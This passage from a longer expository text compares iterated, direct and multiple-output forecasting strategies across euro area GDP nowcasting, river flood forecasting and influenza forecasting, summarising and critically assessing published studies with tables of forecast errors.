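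### Results from one to nine months ahead

Kuzin and colleagues used GDP from 1992 to early 2008 and tested 23 monthly indicators one at a time. The indicators cover industrial production, surveys, interest and exchange rates, money and loans, raw material prices and car registrations. For each quarter from the end of 1999 to the start of 2008, they made nine forecasts, three during the quarter and six in the two quarters before it. The data were final, revised figures, but each forecast used only the months of data that would have been published at the time.

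The benchmark is the average of past growth, which had forecast better than a simple autoregression. The table gives MSFEs relative to this benchmark, averaged over the indicators. AR-MIDAS is a MIDAS regression that includes the latest known GDP growth, as in the example above. The second column, worked out from the publication dates, shows how many quarters separate the target from the latest known growth figure.

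| Months ahead | Quarters since latest GDP | MIDAS | AR-MIDAS | Mixed-frequency VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 4 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.99 |

AR-MIDAS is more accurate than the VAR up to four months ahead and less accurate from five months on. Comparing the two methods indicator by indicator gives the same crossover. The average ratio of the AR-MIDAS error to the VAR error rises from 0.76 at one month to 1.27 at nine.

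The advantage at short horizons depends on the GDP term. Plain MIDAS, which lacks this term, is also a direct method but does no better than the VAR one month ahead. The AR-MIDAS error also rises in steps, which are largest where the latest GDP figure becomes a quarter older. The VAR uses past GDP only through estimated monthly growth, usually with one or two monthly lags, so it may capture the link between neighbouring quarters poorly. Kuzin and colleagues also attribute the advantage to the more flexible dynamics of AR-MIDAS.

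The results also depend on the indicator. With the price index for industrial raw materials, plain MIDAS had a lower error than the VAR at every horizon (0.53 against 0.66 at one month, and 0.97 against 1.00 at nine). With M1, a measure of cash and bank deposits available on demand, the VAR's error fell from 0.81 at one month to 0.63 at nine, while that of AR-MIDAS rose from 0.62 to 1.01. Without M1, the VAR's average error at nine months would be about 1.01 instead of 0.99, no better than that of the mean of past growth.

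Averaging the forecasts from all the indicators reduced the errors of each method and narrowed the gap between them. The averaged AR-MIDAS forecast was at least as accurate as the averaged VAR forecast up to six months ahead, but its MSFE was 15% higher than the VAR's at eight and nine months.

### Why the order differs from stock variance

Growth returns to its average quickly, so by nine months there is little left to predict. Iteration then has the advantage because a direct regression still has to estimate coefficients that should be close to zero. Iteration also had the advantage for the correctly specified AR(1) and, on average, for American series at two years.

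For the euro area, the first nine-month forecast is estimated from at most 24 pairs of quarters, and one from the middle of the test period from about 40. Besides the constant, plain MIDAS has three parameters to estimate and AR-MIDAS has four. If none of these parameters helps, they raise the MSFE by roughly their number divided by the number of pairs, or about 8% and 10% with 40 pairs. The actual MSFEs were 9% and 14% higher than the mean's, so estimation error could explain most of the difference.

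The 2009 study of stock variance used thousands of daily returns, so estimation added little error to the forecasts, and the iterated GARCH model's single decay rate was probably the bigger problem. But that study's longest horizon, 60 trading days, is only about three months, and AR-MIDAS is still ahead at three months for GDP too. The two studies' results therefore differ mainly in which method is better at the shortest horizons.

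The evidence on GDP is limited. The test covers 34 quarters and ends before the recession of 2008 and 2009. It also doesn't isolate the effect of iterating, because the models differ in their lags and their use of past GDP too.

### When the two methods give the same forecast

The two methods can also be equivalent. Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2010), in *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions*, consider a hidden factor that follows an AR(1) with coefficient ρ and a monthly indicator that measures the factor with noise. A Kalman filter forecast that uses only this indicator is a weighted sum of the indicator's past values. The weights are multiplied by ρ(1 − κ) for each month back, where κ is the fraction of each surprise that the filter uses to correct its estimate of the factor. The exponential MIDAS curve can reproduce this geometric decline exactly.

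The water tank from the earlier example has this structure, with ρ = 0.95. Its noise level implies κ = 0.35, so the weights on past readings shrink by a factor of 0.61 an hour. The best forecast h hours ahead is

0.95^h × 0.92 × weighted average of past readings

The horizon changes only the multiplier on the weights. Given unlimited data, a MIDAS regression fitted separately at each horizon would give the same weights and multiplier as iterating the filter. If the forecaster also uses past GDP, an exact match requires a more elaborate MIDAS regression. Where Bai and colleagues found no exact match, the two methods' forecast errors were still almost identical as long as the filter used the right model.

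They then gave the filter a model with one factor when the data had two. The MIDAS forecasts usually had an error variance 10 to 20% lower than the filter's, although the filter was more accurate for some very persistent series. This test favours MIDAS, because its weights were derived from the true process rather than estimated.

For US GDP, with nine monthly indicators and horizons of one to eight quarters, neither method was consistently more accurate. MIDAS had the lower RMSE for five indicators one quarter ahead. The filter had the lower RMSE for seven indicators two quarters ahead and for five indicators eight quarters ahead, with one tie at eight quarters. However, when the indicator was consumer expectations or the gap between long and short interest rates, the MIDAS errors were 14 to 25% lower at every horizon, which suggests that the filter's one-factor model suited those series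 badly.

Bai, Ghysels and Wright stressed the robustness of MIDAS in their 2010 draft. In the published version (2013), they conclude that the two methods give similar forecasts, and that the filter is usually slightly more accurate but much harder to compute. *Mixed-Frequency Time Series Forecasting via Depth-Separable Neural Networks* (2026) still cites the poor scaling of such models to many series as a reason to look for alternatives.

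### MIDAS without a weight curve

A quarter has only three months, so a regression of quarterly growth on monthly data may not need a curve to limit the number of weights. In *U-MIDAS*, Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011) estimate each monthly weight freely by ordinary least squares, which they call unrestricted MIDAS. They simulated 100 quarters of data and compared its forecasts one quarter ahead with those from exponential MIDAS. The table shows the average ratio of the MSFE of unrestricted MIDAS to that of exponential MIDAS. Persistence is the coefficient linking each series to its value in the previous month, week or day.

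| Persistence | Monthly data (3 per quarter) | Weekly data (12) | Daily data (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.23 |

Free weights help with persistent monthly data and hurt with weekly or daily data, where there are too many weights to estimate. With monthly data, they forecast better than the exponential curve even when the simulated weights followed that curve exactly. The curve probably did worse because estimating it requires a numerical search.

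The advantage mostly disappears in real nowcasts. For euro area GDP from 2003 to 2006, with roughly 140 indicators, the median ratio was 0.99 at one month, 1.00 at two and 0.99 at three. Extending the test to 2010 raised these to 1.09, 1.06 and 1.01, because the collapse in output around the end of 2008 distorted the free weights. The unrestricted regressions had fitted the historical data over 10% better on average, so much of the improvement must have been chance. Choosing by frequency is still common. For example, *High-frequency Density Nowcasts of U.S. State-Level Carbon Dioxide Emissions* (2025) uses free weights for monthly and quarterly data and a curve for weekly data.

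### Newer comparisons

Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, repeated the comparison for the 19-country euro area, using the data available at the time of each nowcast. Their MIDAS benchmark selects from a large set of indicators by shrinking the coefficients of unhelpful ones to zero. Their mixed-frequency VAR uses GDP and six monthly series. The table gives the VAR's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, with both models estimated on data for the euro area as a whole.

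| Forecast period | 2 months ahead | 1 month ahead | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

In both periods, the VAR compares least well at the end of the quarter, which agrees with the 2009 results. The second row almost entirely reflects the pandemic and its aftermath. At two months, the 12 quarters from 2020 on account for more than 99.9% of the benchmark's total squared error. The study includes no horizon beyond two months, so it does not test the VAR's earlier advantage at five to nine months.

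Babii and colleagues also fitted one MIDAS regression to all 19 countries and combined the national nowcasts, to try to overcome the shortage of quarterly data. This was more accurate than the benchmark over the full period but less accurate before the pandemic, when separate regressions for each country were better. An average of three kinds of MIDAS nowcast was more reliable, with an RMSE 20 to 30% below the benchmark's at all three horizons. It was also more accurate than the VAR in every case except two months ahead over the full period.

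Results from more complex models are also mixed. *A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data* (2026) compares six models on several economic series and finds that the benefit of modelling monthly data varies with the series and the period. Only MIDAS forecast the unemployment rate accurately. For several other series, a method based on decision trees was competitive even though it used only the last month of each quarter.

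## River floods, from hours to days ahead

River forecasters can use rain that has already fallen, because it takes time to reach the gauge, the station that measures a river's level or flow. Monthly figures help to forecast euro area growth for a similar reason: they are published before GDP. The land that drains to a gauge is its catchment, and the time that water takes to travel from the farthest part of the catchment to the gauge is the time of concentration. This time limits how far ahead the rain already on the ground can help. Beyond that limit, a forecaster needs a forecast of the rain itself.

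Take an invented catchment in which each millimetre of rain adds 2 cubic metres per second (m³/s) to the river's flow after one hour, 5 after two hours and 3 after three hours. With r for the hourly rain, the flow is

flow(t) = 10 + 2r(t−1) + 5r(t−2) + 3r(t−3)

After a dry spell, 10 mm of rain fell in one hour and 20 mm in the next. Over the coming three hours, 30, 10 and 0 mm will fall, but the weather service forecasts 20, 10 and 0 mm.

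| Hours ahead | Share of weight on rain already fallen | Flow from fallen rain only | Flow with the rain forecast | Actual flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 30% | 70 | 190 | 240 |
| 4 | 0% | 10 | 120 | 150 |

Without future rain as an input, the forecast peak comes an hour too early and reaches little more than half the actual height. Adding the rain forecast corrects the timing, but the forecast peak is still 50 m³/s too low.

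The limit varies widely between places. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) notes that flood waves take time to travel along a river, while small urban catchments respond to heavy rain much faster. A flash flood model for cities therefore depends on forecast weather even at the shortest horizons. The model in Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* uses weather forecasts to estimate whether a flash flood is likely within 24 hours.

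### Adding rain to each kind of forecast

An iterated forecast needs rainfall data for every step up to the target time. *C-STRIDE* (2026), a model that maps flood depths across a river basin, uses this method. One network forecasts the water depth at each gauge one step ahead. The model adds these depths and the rainfall supplied for that step to its recent observations, then repeats the forecast without new gauge readings. Errors can enter through both the forecast depths and the forecast rain.

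A direct forecast can leave out future rain. If wet hours tend to follow wet hours in the invented catchment, a regression without future rain for the flow three hours ahead would give the latest hour's rain a weight above 3, because heavy rain now also suggests more to come. The forecaster can instead add forecast rain for the next two hours as extra predictors. A multiple-output model can also either include forecast rain or leave it out.

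A model trained only on rain that fell will rely too heavily on rain forecasts when it has to use them. One remedy is to train on archived forecasts, but these cover fewer years than weather observations. *AIFL* (2026), a global model of daily river flow, is trained first on a reconstruction of past weather and then on archived forecasts. The second stage also helps correct a bias towards too much rain in the weather data.

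### Three network designs on two Taiwanese rivers

Chang, Chiang and Chang (2007), in *Multi-step-ahead neural networks for flood forecasting*, compared three ways to forecast floods up to four hours ahead. They used hourly data from storms between 1988 and 2000 in two river basins, the Da-Chia in central Taiwan (1,236 square kilometres) and the Kee-Lung near Taipei (204 square kilometres). The time of concentration is at most three hours. The networks' 12 inputs were the flow at one gauge and the rain at three stations for each of the latest three hours. The networks received no rain forecasts.

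The multiple-output network forecast all four hours at once. The direct method used a separate network for each hour. One version kept all 12 inputs, and the other dropped any input more than three hours older than the target, which left eight inputs at two hours ahead and four at three. The serial method also used a separate network for each hour, but its inputs included the forecasts for the hours in between. The table gives the RMSE in m³/s on storms that Chang and colleagues held out for testing.

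| River and hours ahead | Multiple-output | Direct, 12 inputs | Direct, fewer inputs | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da-Chia, 1 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Da-Chia, 2 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| Da-Chia, 3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Da-Chia, 4 | 77.2 | – | – | 66.7 |
| Kee-Lung, 1 | 33.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Kee-Lung, 2 | 66.5 | 57.1 | 47.8 | 41.4 |
| Kee-Lung, 3 | 96.3 | 89.3 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
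| Kee-Lung, 4 | 112.4 | – | – | 83.3 |

Direct and serial forecasts are identical at one hour because there is no earlier forecast to add. At three hours, the serial network's MSFE is 25% below that of the better direct network on the Da-Chia and 20% below it on the Kee-Lung. The multiple-output network is the worst throughout. Chang and colleagues attribute this to fitting all the horizons at once, which forces a compromise between them.

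They conclude that direct and serial networks are both accurate one or two hours ahead, and that only the serial ones remain satisfactory on both rivers after that. The serial networks clearly rank higher, but the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory forecasts is less clear. Their skill score compares each forecast with the assumption that the flow will stay at its latest value. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than that assumption. Three hours ahead, the direct network with fewer inputs did well on the Kee-Lung, scoring 0.68 against 0.74 for the serial network, but on the Da-Chia it scored 0.40 against 0.55. At four hours, the serial network's score on the Da-Chia fell to 0.43, close to the direct network's score there at three hours.

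Chang and colleagues built no direct network for four hours ahead, so they could compare against direct forecasts only up to three hours ahead. Their rule for dropping old inputs would have left a four-hour direct network with no inputs. Each river's test set has only three storms, so one large flood can dominate the RMSE.

### How the serial networks differ from an iterated forecast

Chang and colleagues introduce the serial design as a chain of identical one-step predictors, which would make it an iterated forecast. The networks they built were not identical, however, as their inputs show:

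| Hours ahead | Observed flows | Observed rain readings | Forecast flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Because the networks have different numbers of inputs, each has its own weights. Each also has its own target hour, and Chang and colleagues do not describe fitting the chain jointly. They passed a network's forecasts to the next network only if the forecasts' skill score was above 0.5. This check implies that the later networks learned from forecast flows rather than observed ones, although Chang and colleagues do not state this explicitly. The design is therefore close to the direct-recursive hybrid that Green and colleagues define in *Stratify*, in which each horizon has a separate model that uses the earlier predictions.

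A network trained on forecasts can learn how much weight to give them. If the two-hour forecast is usually too low in a rising flood, the three-hour network can compensate. A plain one-step model cannot do this, because it uses its own forecasts as if they were measurements. The Taiwanese result does not contradict the idea that errors accumulate in iterated forecasts, because the study did not include any iterated forecasts. Yang and Bao (2021), in *Comprehensive Learning Particle Swarm Optimization Enabled Modeling Framework for Multi-step-ahead Influenza Prediction*, nevertheless cite what appears to be this study as a success for the "iterated strategy" in long-term flood forecasting.

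A likely explanation for the serial networks' advantage is that they were easier to fit on so few storms, seven for training on the Da-Chia and 11 on the Kee-Lung. They had no extra information, because the one-hour forecast is a function of the same 12 inputs that the larger direct network receives. At three hours ahead on the Da-Chia, that direct network had 113 weights and constants to estimate, and the serial network had 49. The smaller direct network also had 49, but it received only the latest hour of flow and rain, while the serial network also received the older hours, condensed into two forecasts.

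*Modeling freshwater inflow to a tropical estuary using stochastic and neural-network approaches* (2026) reports poor results for monthly river flows in Brazil when a network runs on its own output. In both test settings, the simplest network, which used only past flow, predicted flow less accurately than the mean flow did. But the study compares these errors with one-step errors, and a direct forecast's errors would also grow with a longer horizon.

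### Encoder-decoder networks and Google's flood model

Many recent flood models have an encoder and a decoder, often both LSTMs. The encoder processes past weather one step at a time and builds up a memory that can represent wet soil or a layer of snow. Starting from this memory, the decoder uses the forecast weather at each step of the forecast period to predict the flow. This resembles iteration, but the basic design passes only the memory from one step to the next, not the forecast flow. The Taiwanese group later adopted this kind of network in Kao, Zhou and colleagues' *Exploring a Long Short-Term Memory based Encoder-Decoder Framework*.

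Google's first global model has this structure. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, gave the encoder 365 days of past weather and the decoder seven days of weather forecasts. They left out recent river flow because many places have no live readings. An earlier Google system, described in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021), used live readings but covered only large rivers with gauges.

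The handover from encoder to decoder can cause a false jump at the start of a forecast. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) found that the decoder sometimes received a memory outside its normal range and spent the first few days returning to that range, whatever the weather. The second version of their model removes the handover by running two stacked LSTMs through both the past and the forecast period. It also adds forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. This version now supplies the river forecasts on Google's public Flood Hub, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026).

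Cohen and colleagues score the forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the MSFE relative to always forecasting the mean flow. These are the median scores of the second version on rivers whose past records were part of the training data:

| Weather inputs | Same day | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| With GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Better weather input adds more to the score at seven days than on the same day, as expected, because most of the water has yet to fall. The difference is smaller in relative terms. Judging by the medians, GraphCast cuts the squared error by about 23% on the same day and 28% at seven days. On rivers left out of training, the median score at seven days was 0.37 for both the old version and the new one without GraphCast, and 0.48 with GraphCast. For these rivers, the improvement at long horizons came from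 the better weather forecasts, not from the new network or the larger training set.

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026) reports a gain of six days on gauged rivers and one day on ungauged ones, meaning that the new version's forecasts that far ahead were not significantly worse than the old version's same-day estimates. The gain on gauged rivers reflects the combined effect of new weather data, a new network and more training rivers. A referee in the paper's public discussion also asked whether some test rivers had records in the new training data but not in the old, which would exaggerate the improvement.

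The choice of network also matters less at long horizons in other comparisons. *HydroDiffusion* (2025) compares an encoder-decoder LSTM with a state-space model, another kind of network with memory, on 531 US catchments using forecast weather. The state-space model was more accurate in roughly 60 to 70% of catchments one day ahead, but in 45 to 56% four days ahead. The structure of the river can matter more than the handover. In *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), both of Google's network designs had an R² (the share of the variation explained) below 0.15 on data from 2024 and 2025, while a model that also tracks how water moves downstream reached 0.39.

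Iteration can still help when recent flow is available. Acuña Espinoza, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Everything everywhere all at once*, forecast hourly flow at 138 gauges in south-western Germany. Their LSTM uses the flow of the last three hours as input, and during the forecast its own predictions replace the missing readings. The LSTM's memory already carries much of this information forward, yet feeding the predictions back in made the forecasts more accurate. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think this smooths the change from observed to forecast flow. During training they added noise to the observed flows, so the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs.

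The network also mixes data frequencies, much as a MIDAS regression does. It takes hourly values for the past four days and daily values for the 360 days before them, which shortens the input from 8,736 steps to 456. Its median NSE averaged 0.89 over horizons up to 21 hours, compared with 0.85 for LARSIM, the physical model that several European flood agencies use. Both models received the same weather forecasts. The study does not include a direct version of the network, so it cannot show whether iteration is better.

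Testing forecasting methods with perfect knowledge of future weather can give a misleading ranking. Saint-Fleur, Gaume and colleagues (2026), in *Testing discharge assimilation strategies to enhance short-range AI-based operational rainfall–runoff forecasts*, compared methods one to seven days ahead on US and French rivers. One method was a simple neural network that used recent flow readings and forecast the flow directly. The others combined recent readings with the output of an LSTM or a conventional model. When the input was the actual future weather, recent readings consistently improved the conventional model's forecasts, but improved the LSTM's mainly where it had done badly. When the input was a set of alternative weather forecasts, the ranking changed markedly. The LSTM did relatively worse because its flow forecasts were too similar to one another and understated the uncertainty.

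### Errors at the flood peak

Average errors cover every hour or day, but flood warnings depend on a few high flows. Chang and colleagues give no separate error for peaks, though their graphs show large differences. In one test flood on the Kee-Lung, the direct and multiple-output forecasts swung up and down around the peak at horizons beyond two hours. At four hours, the serial forecasts still followed the general course of the flood, but they too missed some of the highest flows. Chang and colleagues suggested that rain forecasts could extend the useful horizon. *Integrating hydrometeorological information for rainfall-runoff modelling by artificial neural networks* (Chiang and Chang, 2009) later tested forecasts from radar and weather models.

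Nearing and colleagues scored flood events separately. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of floods that the model forecast with the share of its warnings that were correct. Their benchmark was GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system run by European agencies. For floods of a size that occurs on average once every one, two or five years, Google's forecasts five days ahead did not score significantly worse than GloFAS's estimates for the same day. The scores were still low. For five-year floods, the average F1 for Google's model ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, where 1 is perfect.

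For the second version, Cohen and colleagues report no scores for flood events. They find that GraphCast improves the timing of rises and falls but makes the forecast flows less variable. Several commenters in the public discussion warned that this lower variability could lead to underestimated peaks at long horizons, where the reported gains are largest. Daily averages hide part of the problem, because a small river can rise and fall within a day.

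Forecasts that minimise squared error tend to be smooth because they average over possible outcomes. In the invented catchment, suppose the next hour will bring either no rain or 40 mm, with equal probability, and the hour after will be dry. Three hours from now, the flow will be either 70 or 270 m³/s. The forecast with the lowest MSFE is their average, 170. If the river overflows at 200, this forecast gives no warning of a flood that has a 50% chance of happening. A forecast of the probability of exceeding 200 would be more useful.

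Even a direct measure of peak error can leave out the timing of the peak. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* predicts the peak depth of floods from weather data that end six hours before the peak, with an average error of 0.26 metres. The test supplies the time of the peak, which a forecaster issuing a warning would also have to predict.

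## Influenza, one to ten weeks ahead

Hospitals need to know when an influenza season will peak and how high the peak will be. Each week, health agencies publish the share of medical visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI), which usually means a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. Other infections cause the same symptoms, so this share is only a rough measure of influenza, but the records go back many years.

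### Northern and southern China

Yang and Bao compared iterated, direct and multiple-output forecasts of the ILI rates in northern and southern China from January 2010 to March 2020. They used a neural network with one hidden layer and support vector regression (SVR), which fits a smooth curve and ignores errors below a chosen size. They trained the models on the first two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. For each longest horizon H from 2 to 10 weeks, a search algorithm set each model's tuning parameters and picked its inputs from the latest 20 weekly rates. They ran the whole procedure 20 times and averaged the results. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

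| Model and strategy | North, H = 2 | North, H = 5 | North, H = 10 | South, H = 2 | South, H = 5 | South, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, iterated | 0.579 | 0.750 | 0.862 | 0.600 | 0.778 | 0.961 |
| Network, direct | 0.602 | 0.745 | 0.904 | 0.600 | 0.789 | 0.964 |
| Network, multiple-output | 0.616 | 0.716 | 0.842 | 0.594 | 0.779 | 0.951 |
| SVR, iterated | 0.601 | 0.701 | 0.846 | 0.610 | 0.799 | 0.977 |
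| SVR, direct | 0.594 | 0.743 | 0.907 | 0.606 | 0.800 | 0.973 |
| SVR, multiple-output | 0.590 | 0.699 | 0.818 | 0.672 | 0.794 | 0.980 |

Among the northern networks, the iterated one has the lowest error at H = 2 and the multiple-output one has the lowest at H = 5 and H = 10. The multiple-output network's MSFE is 13% higher than the iterated one's at H = 2, 9% lower at H = 5 and 5% lower at H = 10. Taking all their measures together, Yang and Bao conclude that iterated forecasts are better below H = 4 and multiple-output forecasts are better from H = 4 on. They say this is because errors accumulate under iteration, while the multiple-output model preserves the dependence between future weeks.

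The other results do little to support this turning point. With SVR in the north, the multiple-output forecasts already had a slightly lower RMSE at H = 2, and they never differed significantly from the iterated ones. With the network in the north, the difference was significant only at H = 2 and H = 5. In the south, the multiple-output network was more accurate at H = 2 and 3 but less accurate at 4 and 5, and no strategy was clearly best. The most consistent finding is that direct forecasts did badly in the north at long horizons. At H = 10, their MSFE was 15% higher than that of the iterated forecasts with SVR and 10% higher with the network.

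The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 20 runs use the same data and differ only in the random choices made during the search and training, so a significant difference would probably recur in another run, but not necessarily in another winter. The test period has only three complete seasons. The last one peaked around the end of January 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading in China, and a rate based on symptoms also includes COVID-19 patients. The SVR results have a further weakness because standard SVR can return only one value, so Yang and Bao had to use a different algorithm for the multiple-output version.

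The figures for H = 10 are averages over all ten weeks, not errors in the tenth week. The RMSE formula is ambiguous on this point, but the scores for the timing of the peak show the averaging. These scores average whole-week errors over three seasons and 20 runs, so if the score at H = 2 covered only the second week, it would be a multiple of 1/60. The northern iterated network scored 1.5417, which is 185/120, so the score must cover both weeks. The scores at other horizons fit the same rule. If the RMSE works the same way, this network's error over weeks 6 to 10 alone was about 0.96, well above the table's ten-week figure of 0.862.

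### Timing the peak

The peak week error is the number of weeks between the highest actual rate of a season and the highest forecast rate. Yang and Bao found the forecast peak separately for each lead time, so the three-week score, for example, uses only forecasts made three weeks ahead. They then averaged over the lead times. These are the errors at H = 10, in weeks:

| Region and model | Iterated | Direct | Multiple-output |
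|---|---|---|---|
| North, network | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| North, SVR | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| South, network | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| South, SVR | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

Iterated forecasts had the smallest timing error in 23 of the 36 combinations of region, model and horizon. The main exception was SVR in the south, where multiple-output forecasts were best at every horizon above 2. The ranking can also change with the choice of measure. For the northern network at H = 10, the multiple-output version had the lowest RMSE, but the iterated version predicted the timing of the peak more accurately.

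Yang and Bao suggest that iterated forecasts capture some information about the future because they use predicted values as inputs. But those values, like the ones in the serial flood networks, add no new data. A more likely explanation is that forecasts many weeks ahead are nearly flat, so small errors in a separately fitted model can move the predicted peak a long way.

A simple benchmark for these errors is a forecast that always repeats the latest rate. It places the peak one week late when made one week ahead and two weeks late when made two weeks ahead, so its average error at H = 2 is 1.5 weeks. None of the six methods beat that in the north, where their errors ranged from 1.54 to 2.32 weeks. In the south, their errors ranged from 1.42 to 1.57 weeks. At H = 10 the benchmark error rises to 5.5 weeks, and every method beat it except the two direct models in the south. The benchmark error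 would be lower if the search for the forecast peak stopped at the end of the season, which Yang and Bao put in the eighth week of the year.

In early December, a hospital would also want a single forecast path for the coming weeks that shows when the peak will come. A season's three-week-ahead forecasts, each issued in a different week, can be highest in the right week even if no single path issued that season showed a peak.

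### Ten US regions, week by week

American data show the crossover in individual weeks. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) forecast ILI rates one to four weeks ahead in ten US regions. They had about 20 years of weekly data and tested each model on the later part of each region's record. Two of their 26 entries are versions of the same LSTM network, with identical layers and training settings and the latest 52 weeks as input. One is iterated, and the other is labelled "direct" but returns all four weeks at once, so it is a multiple-output model. The table gives their MSFEs on rescaled rates.

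| Weeks ahead | Iterated | Multiple-output | Multiple-output / iterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.564 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.829 | 0.735 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.478 | 0.449 | 0.94 |

The iterated network ranks second of the 26 entries at one week and 13th over all four weeks. Many entries have similar scores, so the fall in rank makes its errors look worse than they are. Its average error is only 6% higher than that of the multiple-output version, which ranks ninth.

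The multiple-output network becomes the most accurate at week 2. If we average the errors over weeks 1 to H, as Yang and Bao did, it becomes the most accurate only at H = 3, because its poor first week raises the average. A turning point in Yang and Bao's averages may therefore also come later than the corresponding one in single-week errors.

The multiple-output network probably forecasts the first week poorly because it is fitted to all four weeks together. Week 4 accounts for 41% of its total squared error and week 1 for only 8%, so training does more to reduce the later errors. Other networks also do worse in the first week when they are trained on all four. When Jafari and colleagues trained a convolutional network for the first week alone, its error for that week fell from 0.322 to 0.158. A forecaster could use the iterated LSTM for week 1 and the multiple-output one for weeks 2 to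 4, but this would lower the average error by only about 1%.

Jafari and colleagues also note that nearly all of the best entries forecast all four weeks in a single pass, and they attribute this to errors accumulating under iteration. Apart from the LSTM pair, however, the iterated entries differ from the others in more than strategy. One is an AR(1), which had the highest error of all at four weeks, 1.981. With only one lag, it cannot distinguish a rising epidemic from a falling one. The rest are pretrained forecasting models that were not trained on influenza data. Three of those, the Chronos-Bolt models, may not be iterated, since the paper's appendix describes them as producing several steps directly.

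The amount of training data made a larger difference than the strategy. In a separate six-month test, Jafari and colleagues trained another network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, on either three or 20 years of ILI rates. The longer record cut the average error by 27%. All the gain came from forecasts two to four weeks ahead, and the error at one week rose.

### The model that won the 2023–24 season

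A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in a common format, scores them and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. About 30 teams take part (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). Since 2021–22, teams have forecast the number of people admitted to hospital with influenza each week. For every state and week, a team submits 23 quantiles, which are values that admissions should stay below with probabilities from 1% to 99%. The weighted interval score (WIS) extends the absolute error to a set of quantiles, and lower scores are better.

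FluSight's baseline is an iterated forecast. It draws past weekly changes at random, flips their signs half the time, and adds them to the latest figure week by week, so the median stays flat while the range widens. Only 6 of 23 models beat this baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in the following season, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

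Flusion, the model that ranked first in 2023–24, averages two direct forecasts and one iterated forecast (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The direct forecasts come from gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Their target is the change from the latest observed value to the value in the week being forecast, and the horizon is one of up to 114 inputs. The iterated forecast comes from an autoregression with eight weekly lags, an input that marks the weeks around Christmas, and coefficients shared by all the states.

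The boosting models also trained on two older data sources, admissions at a selected group of hospitals and a version of the ILI rate adjusted for positive tests. Ray and colleagues later scored the parts separately and reran the main boosting model without the older sources.

| Model | Strategy | Training data | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | Direct | Admissions and two older sources | 30.3 |
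| Boosting | Direct | Admissions only | 41.5 |
| Autoregression | Iterated | Admissions only | 39.5 |
| FluSight baseline | Iterated | Admissions only | 48.5 |

With all the data, the direct model would have ranked first that season on its own. With admissions alone, it did slightly worse than the iterated autoregression, so much of its advantage came from the extra data. The admissions record then contained only one normal influenza season, very little for a model with so many inputs. Ray and colleagues did not train the autoregression on the older sources, so we do not know how much it would have gained from them. The scores are averaged over the current week and the next three, which would hide any change in which model did better as the horizon grew.

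### Epidemic models that iterate by construction

A mechanistic model forecasts an epidemic by simulating how people infect each other. The simplest is the SIR model, which divides a population of N into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, give its equations in continuous time. In weekly steps they become

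new infections = β × S × I / N

next S = S − new infections

next I = I + new infections − γ × I

Here β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. The equations compute each week's values from the previous week's, so forecasting the fourth week requires forecasting the first three.

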